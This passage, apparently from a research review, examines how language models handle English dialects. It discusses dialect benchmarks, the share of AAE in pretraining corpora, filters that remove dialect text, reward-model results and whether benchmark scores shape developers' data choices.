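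The most likely cause is a difference in what the players knew. *MD3*'s target words lean towards Western people and things, and Srirag and colleagues note that the American players were more familiar with them. Indian games took 6.8 turns on average, compared with 4.1 for American games. An Indian player who had to describe "Billie Holiday" explained "Billie" and "Holiday" separately. Another led a partner to "Adele" with the clue "idli", a breakfast food whose name sounds similar. A model that can't follow the idli clue still fails an Indian user, but it fails for lack of shared knowledge, which a test that only rewrites grammar would not reveal.

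The controls are imperfect. GPT-4's normalised versions averaged 43 words, down from 57, and the missing words may have included clues, which would cancel out any benefit from mainstream grammar. Srirag and colleagues also left out conversations that GPT-4 had summarised instead of normalising, and those that Multi-VALUE couldn't rewrite, so both comparisons use slightly mismatched sets. A similar mismatch inflated the Chicano English gap on MMLU.

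When GPT-4 could choose from a list of all the target words, its gap shrank to 6.3 points, which could easily be chance with samples of this size. Llama 3 had a 10.6-point gap on the list version. One copy trained on 103 American conversations scored 74.6% on American conversations, and another trained on 52 Indian conversations scored 74.4% on Indian ones. So the models seem to understand much of what Indian players say, and to have trouble mainly when they must produce the word without a list.

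Later work has used these conversations to improve models. For example, in *Predicting the Target Word of Game-playing Conversations using a Low-Rank Dialect Adapter*, Srirag, Joshi and Eisenstein trained a small add-on that adapts a model to a dialect. This doesn't show how a leading 2026 model would do on the original test.

### English within DialectBench's 281 varieties

*DIALECTBENCH* (Faisal, Ahia and colleagues, 2024) gathers existing datasets for ten tasks in 281 varieties of many languages, but it has very little coverage of English dialects.

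The AAE data are tweets used for dependency parsing, in which a program marks the grammatical links between words. The Singaporean English data are used for parsing and for labelling parts of speech. Neither task tests whether a program understands what a sentence means. The sentiment data are entirely Arabic. The question-answering data include English speakers from several regions, but Faisal and colleagues caution that these scores mostly reflect accents and transcription errors.

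On parsing, the models' scores for other varieties of English averaged 34% lower, in relative terms, than their score for mainstream English, the largest such difference of any language group. The comparison with other languages is unfair, though, because the models had learned to parse from mainstream English examples. This gave mainstream English an advantage over its other varieties that standard Arabic or Portuguese didn't have over their dialects.

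*DIALECTBENCH* also tests whether models can name a variety, and this is still hard for newer models. *Should LLMs, like, Generate How Users Talk?* tested 17 models and reports that even frontier models identified the dialect of a dialogue less than 70% of the time, and less than 50% of the time for Canadian English. A pipeline generated these dialogues, so they are not natural text. A model also doesn't need to name a dialect to understand it, just as the *BESSTIE* annotators could presumably understand comments whose country of origin they couldn't guess.

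### AAE texts with mainstream translations

The best way to get matched pairs from natural text is to translate what dialect speakers wrote or said into mainstream English. In *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation*, Deas, Grieser and colleagues (2023) did this with 346 short texts from tweets, Reddit posts and comments, recorded interviews, hip-hop lyrics and focus groups about grief in Harlem. Four people who identify as speakers of African American English wrote the mainstream versions.

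Translating dialect tweets into mainstream English reverses ReDial's method, so it avoids the risk that paid rewriters overdo the dialect. However, the mainstream version may be tidier than anything the tweet's author would have posted. Some of the tweets have capital letters and spellings that reflect personal style, and translation removes these along with the dialect.

Deas and colleagues tested models on two tasks. Four models, including GPT-4, translated texts between the two varieties. GPT-3 and two older models predicted words that the researchers had hidden. Hidden words were harder to predict in AAE, especially verb phrases, where much of AAE's distinctive grammar occurs. Translation is a better test of comprehension, though, because a reader can understand a sentence without being able to predict its words.

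AAE speakers judged that the models preserved meaning and tone less well when translating from AAE than when translating into it. This suggests that the models have trouble interpreting AAE, as well as producing it. The models tended to delete swear words, which would change the tone, but the difference also appeared in texts without any.

GPT-4 misread a speaker who said, "It used to be broken controllers", meaning that there used to be broken controllers. It turned the sentence into "It used to be that controllers would break." In their rewriting study, Pan and colleagues also found existential "it" harmful, but their program had put it into questions, where some AAE speakers reject it. This speaker used it in an ordinary statement. One example can't establish how often GPT-4 makes this error, but it makes the rule-based finding more believable.

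Negative concord, by contrast, caused many errors for RoBERTa in the VALUE experiments, but Deas and colleagues judged that their models usually understood double negatives, "ain't" and habitual "be". These results may not conflict, because the models differ and Deas and colleagues read through outputs rather than counting errors for each feature. Perhaps larger models learn the features that look unusual but still miss those that look like mainstream English. "He faded", meaning "he's high", fits this pattern, since one model left "faded" unchanged.

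Both kinds of study suggest that text with more dialect features is harder for models. GPT-4's results differed most between the two varieties on the tweets, which had the most AAE features. They differed much less on the focus groups, where most participants were college-educated professionals and used fewer AAE features. In ReDial, accuracy also generally fell as a program added more features. The tweets also had the most unusual spelling, so we can't separate the effects of spelling and dialect features using the natural texts, but the program made this possible.

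### Native speakers' ratings of ChatGPT

Most benchmarks can't show what a conversation with a model is like for a dialect speaker. For *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024), Fleisig, Smith and colleagues sent GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 informal texts in ten varieties of English and asked native speakers of each to rate the replies on five-point scales. The varieties were mainstream American and British English, AAE, and Indian, Irish, Jamaican, Kenyan, Nigerian, Scottish and Singaporean English.

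Raters judged that GPT-3.5's replies to the eight non-mainstream varieties showed 9% worse understanding of the message and were 15% more condescending, 19% more stereotyping and 25% more demeaning than its replies to the two mainstream varieties. Raters also found the replies to the eight varieties about 10% more respectful, which is odd given the other results. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that raters may hear mainstream English as respectful. Replies were more stereotyping for all of the eight varieties except AAE.

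The 9% difference in understanding is in the same direction as the gaps in the rewriting studies, but we can't convert it into percentage points of accuracy. Raters can only judge whether the chatbot seems to have understood, and they may miss a mistake in a fluent reply. The types of text also differed, with Reddit posts for the mainstream variety, tweets for AAE, text messages for Singaporean English, and personal letters for most of the rest. A chatbot's answer to a letter meant for a friend may seem odd in any dialect. Each variety also had different raters, and some groups may be stricter than others.

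The study's best-known result about GPT-4 is an 18% rise in the average rating for stereotyping, which Abdullah and Orji incorrectly cite as an 18-point rise. The figure applies only to replies in which Fleisig and colleagues had told both models to imitate the writer's style. In those replies, stereotyping rose by 39% for the two mainstream varieties and 14% for the others, so GPT-4 seems to have imitated writers of all varieties heavy-handedly. The study has no ratings of GPT-4's replies in its normal style, which most users would have seen.

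GPT-4's imitations scored 10% higher for understanding than GPT-3.5's. This fits the idea that better models understand dialect better, though the ReDial results suggest that some gap remains.

### How dialect speakers write to chatbots

None of these studies used messages that dialect speakers had sent to a chatbot. Fleisig and colleagues chose social letters to approximate the informal tone of a chat, but people usually write such letters to someone who shares their dialect. Users may switch to mainstream English with ChatGPT, as they might with a bank clerk.

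There is little evidence on how dialect speakers write to chatbots. One AAE speaker in Fleisig and colleagues' study said that AAE speakers are "familiar with the concept of code-switching", or changing variety to suit the listener, but the speaker was explaining why a chatbot's replies sounded wrong, not how to write to one. Other recent papers are about what the model writes. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025) examines when a model should use AAE, and *Should LLMs, like, Generate How Users Talk?* argues that models should not reproduce up to 90% of a dialect's grammatical features.

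If dialect speakers often switch to mainstream English, tests in dense dialect overstate users' average loss of accuracy. Suppose GPT-5.5's 3.1-point gap on the repaired ReDial items held for every request in AAE. If AAE speakers wrote two-thirds of their requests in mainstream English, their average loss would be about 1 point, but those who rarely switch would lose nearly the full 3.1 points.

Accuracy also doesn't measure the effort of switching dialects. Someone who rewrites a question in mainstream English before sending it has put in time and effort that a mainstream speaker didn't need to, but a benchmark would record no gap. Chat logs could mislead in the same way. If people learn to avoid AAE because a chatbot misread them, the logs will contain little AAE and few misreadings, and the service will look fair because its users have adapted to it.

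People may also switch only partly. An AAE speaker typing to a machine would probably notice "ain't" and change it, but existential "it" is easier to overlook. If Deas and colleagues are right about which features models misinterpret, speakers could leave in the features that cause errors while removing ones that models already handle correctly. A test that varies only the overall amount of dialect would not detect this.

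## How much dialect training data and filters keep

A model may misread a dialect because its training data contained little of it. Pretraining corpora consist largely of web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive, and can run to billions of documents. No one can read that much text, so researchers use software to measure how much of it is in the dialect. The resulting percentages depend heavily on what the software recognises as dialect.

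### A classifier built from tweets and census data

*Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016) introduced the classifier behind the best-known counts of AAE. The researchers couldn't tell which Twitter users spoke AAE, so they used neighbourhoods as a rough guide. They took 59.2 million tweets sent from known US locations in 2013 and matched each location to census data for an area of about 600 to 3,000 residents. For each of the 2.8 million users, they averaged the percentages of Black, white, Hispanic and Asian residents in the places the user had tweeted from.

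They then fitted a statistical model with four vocabularies, one per group, each giving a probability for every word. The model assumes that people who tweet from mostly Black neighbourhoods draw mostly on the first vocabulary, but individual tweets can depart from this. A tweet in mainstream words therefore gets a low AAE score wherever it came from. For any new text, the classifier uses the words to calculate a probability for each of the four categories.

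The method picks up real AAE. "Iont", a spelling of "I don't", was about 930 times as probable in the AAE vocabulary as in the others. The model had no information about grammar, but the users whose words best matched the AAE vocabulary used habitual "be" about 12 times as often in their tweets as the corresponding white-aligned users did.

The classifier treats each word separately and ignores word order. "She a teacher" is AAE, but every word in it is common in mainstream English, so the classifier has almost no evidence that the sentence is AAE. It should work best on tweets full of distinctive spellings and worst on AAE in standard spelling, which many people probably use on web pages.

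Other software looks for dialect grammar directly. One detector, CGEdit, searches for 17 AAE features, including habitual "be" and the missing copula. It is reliable enough to compare large collections of text but not to judge single documents.

### Counts in 12 corpora

For *Data Caricatures*, Deas and colleagues ran the tweet-based classifier on 12 open corpora and counted a document as AAE if AAE was the most probable of the classifier's four categories. The table gives results for some of these corpora.

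| Corpus | Documents classified as AAE (%) |
|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009 |
| RedPajama | 0.007 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01 |
| FineWeb | 0.03 |
| C4 | 0.07 |
| C4 without its block list | 0.11 |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12 |
| Dolma | 0.12 |
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18 |

The share is about one document in 560 for RedPajama-v2 and one in 110,000 for FineWeb-Edu, whose builders kept only educational pages. Deas and colleagues give 0.007% as the lowest figure in their abstract because they treat FineWeb-Edu as a baseline and exclude it.

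The published RedPajama-v2 figure of 0.18% comes from a sample and is uncertain. The classifier flagged 684,099 of the 176 million sampled documents, which is 0.39%. The published figure may be an average over files of different sizes. Both figures are well below 1%.

Deas and colleagues conclude that AAE is underrepresented in training data compared with the US population. That seems right, but many AAE speakers write in mainstream English online, so even a perfect copy of the web would contain less AAE than people speak.

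### What speakers found in the flagged documents

Three AAE speakers with a background in linguistics then rated a sample of the flagged C4 documents, 1,054 texts in all. They agreed well on whether a text contained AAE features, with a kappa of 0.75.

| AAE probability from the classifier | Flagged C4 documents | Share with AAE features, according to speakers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7 |
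| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9 |
| Above 0.9 | 120 | 23.0 |

Most of the flagged documents contained no AAE that the speakers could identify, and the classifier did worst on the documents it scored highest. Many of the false alarms were lists of search terms and names of artists such as Lil Wayne. This makes sense because the classifier only counts words. A real AAE sentence also contains common words like "the" and "to", which pull its score towards the middle, but a list of rappers' names has no such words. Many researchers have raised the cutoff to 0.8 to be safe, which may have made their samples worse.

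When each row is weighted by its number of documents, about 42% of the flagged documents contained AAE features. If that rate held for all 280,604 documents flagged in C4, about 118,000 documents would have AAE features, or 0.03% of the corpus instead of 0.07%. However, the rows cover only about 60,000 documents. The rest apparently scored below 0.5, and nobody checked documents in that range for AAE features.

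The check covers only false alarms, so 0.03% isn't a fully corrected figure. Nobody looked for AAE in the about 365 million C4 documents that the classifier didn't flag. If one in 1,000 of those contained some AAE, that would be 365,000 documents, more than the classifier flagged in total. The true share could be lower or higher than the published one, depending partly on whether a news article that quotes one AAE sentence counts. Nobody has published the share of unflagged documents that contain AAE, though AAE speakers could estimate it by reading a random sample of them, preferably from sites where AAE is likely.

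Comparisons between corpora have a similar problem. RedPajama-v2 is lightly filtered, so it probably has more pages of search terms as well as more AAE, and the classifier counts both as AAE. Some of the difference between it and FineWeb-Edu may come from junk that any sensible filter would remove.

Even the documents with AAE features often aren't good examples of the dialect. The speakers thought 51% of the ones in C4 were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those didn't seem to be by a person at all, and others were advertising, such as "Ball out by clicking the link below". About 12% of the flagged C4 documents shared a run of eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics, though eight tokens may be only about six words, so some matches could be coincidence. A model that learned AAE mainly from lyrics and advertisements might recognise "ain't" and still misread an ordinary question in the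 dialect.

Deas and colleagues also report that 24.5% of the C4 texts reinforced stereotypes, but this figure is unreliable because the speakers' ratings on this question agreed no better than chance.

### Filters and sources

C4's block list, the clearest case of a filter that removes AAE, deletes any page containing one of its words. It was originally compiled to keep offensive suggestions out of a search engine. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that the list removed 42% of the documents classified as AAE and 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of the white-aligned ones. The list includes a slur that Black speakers have reclaimed, and it also removed many pages about medicine, science and law.

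Later evidence suggests that the removed pages weren't mostly lists of rappers' names, a possibility these figures left open because they came from the same classifier. The speakers who worked with Deas and colleagues found AAE more often in the pages that the block list had removed than in those it had kept. All 17 features that CGEdit detects were also less common after the filtering, and the missing copula fell especially sharply. But the researchers ran CGEdit only on documents that the tweet-based classifier had picked out, so it couldn't find AAE that the classifier had missed.

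Most newer quality filters don't use word lists. Some compare each page with text the developer considers good, and others ask a language model to rate it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) explains that such filters could disadvantage dialect speakers, since one that keeps whatever resembles Wikipedia will mainly keep mainstream English in a neutral, semi-formal style.

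Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters for language, toxicity and quality on equal numbers of African American English and mainstream English documents from RedPajama-v2. On average, 13 of the 16 gave the mainstream documents better scores. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good text.

This result is weaker than it sounds. The researchers selected AAE documents using a cutoff of 0.8, but in C4 only about 30% of the documents above that cutoff contained AAE features. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, most of the selected documents contained no AAE, and many may have been lists of search terms, which a good filter should score low. The AAE documents were also shorter on average. Finally, the experiment compared average scores, whereas a real filter applies a cutoff, so it doesn't show how many AAE documents each filter would have removed.

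Matched pairs would give a much better test. Researchers could run both versions of each ReDial item through a filter at its usual cutoff and count how often the filter keeps only the mainstream version.

Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filters. Of the 16 filters, 11 scored transcripts of AAE conversations above tweets and lyrics, so these filters don't seem to single out natural AAE speech for removal. Few such transcripts are online.

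In C4, too, removing the block list raises the share of documents classified as AAE only from 0.07% to 0.11%. But the share in FineWeb-Edu is about 30 times lower than in FineWeb, the corpus it was filtered from. A strict filter can apparently remove most of the little AAE there is, but dropping the filters wouldn't make AAE common. These figures don't show whether developers chose the filters because they raised benchmark scores.

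### American and British forms

Counting American and British English is easier, because the two often use different words or spellings for the same thing. Nayeem and Rafiei compiled 1,813 pairs, of which 1,538 differ in spelling, such as "color" and "colour", and 275 in vocabulary, such as "elevator" and "lift". For each pair, they calculated the American form's share of the total occurrences of both forms. If a corpus had "color" 750 times and "colour" 250 times, the American share would be 75%. They then averaged the shares, so a rare pair counts as much as a common one.

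In the six pretraining corpora, the average American share ranged from 73% to 87% for spelling and from 61% to 75% for vocabulary. Wikipedia was the most balanced on both, and BookCorpus, a collection of unpublished novels, was the most American.

Nayeem and Rafiei also examined 21 public datasets for post-training, the stage when developers teach a model to follow instructions and give answers that people like. American forms led in all 21, from 65.3% in Databricks Dolly to 89.7% in WizardLM Evol-Instruct. Overall, they made up 76.17% of 28.9 million matches. Because that figure pools every match, frequent words and large datasets dominate it. OpenOrca alone supplied more than a third of the matches.

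Some word pairs are unreliable. British programmers also write "program", and many Americans write "dialogue". "Torch" counts as the British word for a flashlight, but it is also the name of a widely used software library. Nayeem and Rafiei removed "mail" and "post" from one dataset because "post" often meant an online post. These errors go in both directions and are unlikely to explain a lead that appears in all 27 collections.

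Whether the 76% American share in the post-training data is too high depends on whose writing the data should represent. Nayeem and Rafiei tested whether American and British forms were equally common, but there is no reason to expect them to be. The United States has roughly five times as many people as the United Kingdom, so if residents of both countries wrote equally often, about 83% of the matches would be American. If we add India, Nigeria and Australia, where people mostly follow British conventions, the expected American share is much lower.

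An uneven share also doesn't show that a model works badly for anyone. RefinedWeb has about 600 billion tokens, and roughly a quarter of its spelling matches are British, which is surely enough for a model to learn that "colour" means "color". The same can't be assumed for AAE if its share of documents is anywhere near 0.1%.

### Tokenizers, prediction loss and reward models

Many developers keep their training data private, so another approach is to look for signs of dialect differences in the finished components, as Yang did for tokenizers, language models and reward models.

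Tokenizers split AAE into slightly more pieces than mainstream English, with an average of 0.07 more tokens per word on tweets paired with mainstream translations. Appalachian and Chicano English, as rewritten by Multi-VALUE, also took more tokens than mainstream English, but Indian and Singaporean English took fewer, perhaps because the program drops words such as prepositions. Singaporean English still had the largest accuracy losses in several of the rewriting studies, so token count is a poor guide to how well a model understands a dialect. Yang points out that the ranking roughly follows household incomes in the United States, but with only six varieties, this is probably a coincidence.

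One developer's data can also affect another's model through a shared tokenizer. Nayeem and Rafiei found that StableLM-2, from a British company, splits every word in their list exactly as GPT-4 does, because it reuses an American tokenizer.

Yang's second measure was prediction loss, which is higher when a model assigns a lower probability to the text. All nine base models had a higher loss on the AAE versions of ReDial items than on the mainstream versions. The gap averaged about 0.56 nats (natural-log units) per token and ranged from 0.47 to 0.66. At the average gap, a typical token in the AAE version got about 57% of the probability of one in the mainstream version.

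We would expect this if the models had seen little AAE, so it is useful indirect evidence about training data that outsiders can't inspect. But the rewriters' typing errors and asides would also raise the loss, and a high loss doesn't have to mean poor understanding. Nayeem and Rafiei found that British forms also had a higher loss than American ones in all ten models they tested, even when both versions of a sentence had the same number of tokens, but this doesn't show that the models can't read British English.

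Yang also calculated how training on each ReDial item would adjust a model's weights. The adjustments for the AAE and mainstream versions of one problem were less alike (a similarity of 0.35) than those for two unrelated mainstream problems (0.57). Yang takes this to mean that AAE is harder for models to learn from. A simpler reading is that the measure mostly reflects surface features of the text. Alternating capital and small letters in the mainstream version reduced the similarity further, to 0.29. Unrelated problems from one benchmark also often share stock phrases that the AAE rewriters changed.

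The reward-model results are mixed. Yang gave ten reward models the same correct answer to the mainstream and AAE versions of each question. On average, the models scored the answer higher with the mainstream version for programming problems and with the AAE version for logic and planning. There was no significant difference for maths, and all the effects were small. One developer's reward model gave higher scores with mainstream questions when built on a base model, but with AAE questions when built on the instruction-tuned version of the same model.

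An earlier study, *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025), found a more consistent disadvantage. It tested whether 17 reward models gave the higher score to the better of two answers, and used rules to rewrite both the prompts and the answers into AAE. Accuracy was lower in AAE for all 17 models, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. In one case, the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" The reward model scored a refusal higher in mainstream English, but in AAE it gave the higher score to an answer that revealed the PIN.

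Mire and colleagues also found that all 17 reward models scored the mainstream answers above the rule-written AAE ones, often by a wide margin. But on 2,365 texts that people had written in AAE and others had translated into mainstream English, 11 of the 17 gave the AAE originals a higher average score. The models may have been penalising the awkwardness of the rule-written text more than the dialect. The two results are hard to compare, though, because the texts by real speakers came without prompts, and reward models normally score responses to prompts.

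### The missing training experiment

None of these studies trained a language model on different mixtures of dialect, so they can't show how much of the accuracy gap comes from the data, the filters or any other component. Yang, who acknowledges this limitation, found differences at every stage but didn't show that every stage adds to them. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, so a weakness from pretraining could reappear in the reward model even if the later training added nothing. Nayeem and Rafiei likewise say that finding the cause would require retraining models on rebalanced data.

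A suitable experiment would train several copies of a model on the same amount of text, changing only the filter or the share of AAE, and then compare their dialect gaps on matched pairs. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) shows that the first step, training the models, is practical. It compares models trained on Common Crawl using standard filters, looser filters and no filters, and describes pretraining as "surprisingly resilient" to low-quality text. If that holds up, developers could loosen their filters without much harm to performance in mainstream English.

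However, looser filters might not help AAE speakers much if Common Crawl has so little AAE to begin with. Researchers would learn more by adding a large amount of natural AAE from other sources and checking whether the gap closes. Deas and colleagues warn that collecting such text without AAE speakers' consent could endanger their privacy, so researchers would first have to find people willing to contribute.

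## Whether benchmark scores steer what developers build

Corpora contain little dialect partly because of the sources and filters their developers chose. The steering claim is that developers base these choices on benchmark scores, and that the scores don't show when a choice hurts dialect speakers. Alongside their corpus counts, Deas and colleagues state without qualification that language understanding benchmarks "drive pretraining data curation choices". In their conclusion, they more cautiously describe the benchmarks as "potentially incentivizing" the small amount of AAE in training data.

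The researchers argue that benchmark scores steer what developers build, but they don't test this claim. They expected to find little African American English (AAE) in the corpora because the benchmarks contain little, and they did. But they would also have found little if AAE were simply scarce online.

### What the claim requires

The argument that benchmarks lead developers to neglect dialect has four premises:

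- Developers choose training data, filters and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) by benchmark scores.
- Those benchmarks contain little dialect.
- A choice that makes a model worse at dialect therefore barely lowers its scores.
- Some of the choices that raise scores also make models worse at dialect.

The argument's last premise, which Deas and colleagues leave implicit, is that whatever raises mainstream scores also tends to harm dialect. Without it, the argument fails to show that dialect speakers would consistently lose out, because developers who ignore dialect could still pick filters that happen to keep it.

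The tests' known origins support the premise that they contain little dialect. We can mostly use arithmetic to determine whether worse performance on dialect would show up in the scores.

### How far a dialect gap lowers an average

Suppose a share *p* of a benchmark's items is in dialect, and a model scores *M* on the mainstream items and *g* points lower on the dialect ones. The model's average score is (1 − *p*)*M* + *p*(*M* − *g*), or *M* − *pg*. If 1% of the items are in dialect and the gap is 10 points, the average falls by 0.1 point.

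On MMLU, that would mean about 14 more wrong answers out of 14,042. For a model that scores 64%, the 95% margin of error on a test of that size is about 0.8 points. Comparing two models on the same questions is more precise, but few developers would act on a difference of 0.1 points. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) described two ways of removing duplicate pages as comparable because their results were within 0.2 points of each other on the project's main score.

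A gap that two filters share doesn't affect a developer's choice between them. Suppose filter A produces a model that is 1 point better on mainstream items, while filter B's model is 5 points better on dialect items. Filter B gets the higher average only if dialect makes up more than 1/(1 + 5), or about 17%, of the test. Wu and colleagues put the number of AAE speakers at more than 30 million, roughly 9% of the US population, so filter A would still get the higher average on a test with a proportionate amount of AAE. Adding dialect items to a benchmark may change very little if developers continue to look only at the average.

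### How DCLM chose its filter

The clearest public evidence of how developers choose filters comes from two open datasets released in 2024. One is DCLM-Baseline, which Li and colleagues built with their own testbed, DataComp for Language Models (DCLM). Researchers who use the testbed propose a way to select text, train a model on the selected text with a fixed recipe, and judge the method by how well the model does on 53 tasks. The main scores are MMLU accuracy and CORE, an average over 22 tasks that include HellaSwag. CORE is rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100.

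Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to distinguish good text from ordinary web pages, using different examples of good text each time. They then trained a model with about 7 billion parameters on the pages that each classifier ranked highest.

| Examples of good text | Pages kept (%) | CORE | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction data and popular Reddit explanations | 10 | 41.0 | 29.2 |
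| Instruction data and popular Reddit explanations | 15 | 39.8 | 27.2 |
| Instruction data and popular Reddit explanations | 20 | 38.7 | 24.2 |
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | 10 | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 10 | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 10 | 34.7 | 25.0 |

They chose their filter directly by benchmark scores, adopting the combination with the highest CORE and MMLU scores, which was also the strictest cutoff they tried. Keeping 15% of the pages scored 0.1 point higher on the average of all 53 tasks, so they evidently gave more weight to CORE and MMLU. They also found that human judgements of text quality were of limited use for picking training data.

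None of the 53 tasks tests a dialect of English. Li and colleagues tested for stereotypes, toxic comments and the copying of copyrighted text, but these tests don't compare dialects either. They list fairness among the areas where they hope others will extend the testbed.

One of the rejected classifiers may have removed less AAE, but the evidence is weak. In the DCLM trials, the classifier that used Wikipedia as its model of good text came 5.3 CORE points behind the winner. When Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters, it was one of only three that gave better scores to documents classified as AAE. Most of those documents probably weren't AAE, so we can't conclude that the Wikipedia classifier would have kept more of the dialect.

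Even if it had, a few dialect items in the benchmark wouldn't have put the Wikipedia classifier ahead. With 9% of the test in AAE, it would have needed a lead of more than 50 points on those items to catch up. Keeping 10% of pages beat keeping 15% by only 1.2 CORE points, but the 15% cutoff would still have needed a 12-point lead on the AAE items to catch up.

### How FineWeb-Edu chose its filter

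The other open dataset is FineWeb, which has an educational subset called FineWeb-Edu. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) tested each filtering step by training small models that differed only in their data. They compared the models on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC (a set of school science questions). They chose benchmarks that gave stable results for small models, and cut the large ones to 1,000 questions to save time. If 1% of those 1,000 questions were in dialect, a 10-point accuracy gap on those 10 questions would be one extra wrong answer.

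FineWeb's developers considered how much text a filtering rule removed as well as its effect on benchmark scores. Of the rules they tested from C4, the one that raised scores the most deletes lines that don't end in punctuation, but they left it out because it removed about 30% of the text. They then tried 16 rules of their own and kept three that improved the average score. One of these removes pages where 12% or fewer of the lines end in punctuation. It could plausibly remove a lot of casual writing in any dialect, though nobody seems to have checked.

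Penedo and colleagues remark that earlier teams, such as C4's, mostly designed filtering rules by looking at the data. C4's block list harms dialect speakers, but it is a poor example of benchmarks causing that harm because its purpose was to keep out offensive words.

To make FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3 70B rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching schoolchildren. The instructions reward "a clear and consistent writing style", among other things. The researchers then trained a classifier to imitate these ratings and applied it to all of FineWeb. They kept pages rated 3 or higher because that cutoff gave the best balance between scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning and scores on other tests, such as HellaSwag.

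They also measured how well models trained on each dataset predicted various kinds of text, including tweets collected by Blodgett and colleagues. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

| Measure | FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy (%) | 33 | 37 |
| ARC accuracy (%) | 46 | 57 |
| Perplexity on scientific papers | 32.3 | 23.4 |
| Perplexity on Reddit posts | 23.8 | 29.9 |
| Perplexity on white-aligned tweets | 98.5 | 192.4 |
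| Perplexity on African American-aligned tweets | 246.9 | 575.1 |

A filter that raised the benchmark scores made the model much worse at predicting tweets likely to contain African American English (AAE). Most of this decline has little to do with dialect, because perplexity also nearly doubled on the white-aligned tweets, as one might expect from a filter that selects school material. Measured as prediction loss, the increase on the white-aligned tweets was about four-fifths as large as the increase on the African American-aligned ones.

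Only the remaining fifth could be due to dialect. Perplexity on the African American-aligned tweets was 2.5 times as high as on the white-aligned tweets before the filter and 3.0 times as high after it. The two sets of tweets aren't translations of each other, so differences in topic or spelling could explain some of this, and nobody tested these models on the same questions in both varieties. Still, this is the best available evidence that changes that raise benchmark scores can also make models worse at handling dialect.

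Penedo and colleagues measured dialect performance, and their main text mentions that the FineWeb model predicted AAE tweets better. But they describe choosing the cutoff by benchmark accuracy alone. The dialect result, in an appendix, evidently didn't have the same influence as the scores used to choose the filter. This also complicates the usual explanation that developers harm dialect because they never measure it.

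### Leaderboards and commercial developers

These two projects show that some developers choose data by benchmark scores, but neither team was building a flagship commercial model. Li and colleagues complain that the companies behind Llama, Mistral and Gemma publish at most a coarse description of their training data. We therefore know much less about how the leading companies choose their data.

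Work on leaderboards explains why benchmark scores might steer developers. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility Is in the Eye of the User*, compared what leaderboards reward with what people who use models need. A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy doesn't reward being small, fast or cheap to run, so a developer competing for first place has little reason to work on those qualities. By the same reasoning, a leaderboard that doesn't test dialects gives developers little reason to improve how their models handle them. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, objected that researchers treat collections like GLUE as measures of general ability, although each contains a specific, limited set of tasks. Both papers are arguments about incentives and contain no measurements of what developers did in response.

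*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by visitors' votes. It reports that Meta tested 27 private versions of its models there in the run-up to releasing Llama 4. Companies could publish their best result and withhold the others. This is good evidence that large companies care about a public ranking and consider it when choosing between versions of a model, but it doesn't show how any of those versions handled dialect.

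When developers release a model, they publish the exam, coding and agent scores they want customers to see, but they may use other scores to decide what to build. So a release document without a dialect score doesn't prove that the company never ran a dialect test.

### Objections to the steering claim

One objection is that AAE, especially everyday AAE, is scarce online regardless of what benchmarks contain. Deas and colleagues checked the C4 documents classified as AAE against a list of about 99,000 popular websites. Only 5% of the documents came from a listed site, and most of those were from entertainment sites. Even a developer who tried to keep AAE when filtering Common Crawl would end up with little everyday AAE.

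I take scarcity to be a strong objection to the idea that benchmarks caused most of the shortage, but it doesn't remove their influence.

Developers also use benchmark scores to help decide whether to add text from outside the web crawl. Li and colleagues tried mixing in Wikipedia, books, code and scientific papers. The added text raised the CORE score for models trained on C4 and RefinedWeb but lowered the score from 31.1 to 29.9 for DCLM-Baseline, and they left the added text out of that dataset.

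Models trained on DCLM-Baseline were weak at code and maths, which Li and colleagues attribute to their own focus on language understanding. When they wanted a more broadly useful model, they added large collections of code and mathematical text. Later instruction tuning raised accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems from about 2% to 52.5%. So a project's goals can shape what its models do badly, and developers can fix a weakness quickly when they decide to. But code and mathematical text were already available in bulk, which isn't true of everyday AAE.

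Another objection is that general ability carries over to dialect, so developers who chase mainstream scores help dialect speakers anyway. There is a lot of truth in this. On the original ReDial questions in AAE, Llama 3 8B scored 48.0% and o1-preview scored 86.6%. The difference of almost 39 points is far larger than either model's dialect gap, so an AAE speaker would gain much more from switching to o1-preview than from having Llama 3 8B's gap closed. However, ability doesn't carry over completely, since GPT-5.5 still had a gap of about 3 points in 2026. The FineWeb-Edu tweets also suggest that some ways of raising mainstream scores don't carry over to dialect at all.

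Companies also have user feedback and private tests, which outsiders can't check. Both could alert them to problems that public benchmarks miss. As for feedback, Nayeem and Rafiei found that American forms made up 80.9% of the matches in public preference, reward and safety datasets, compared with 76.2% across all the post-training data they examined. This gives no sign that feedback corrects the tilt towards American English, but the figures don't measure AAE, and companies' own records may look different. Feedback also misses problems with AAE if its speakers switch to mainstream English before they type.

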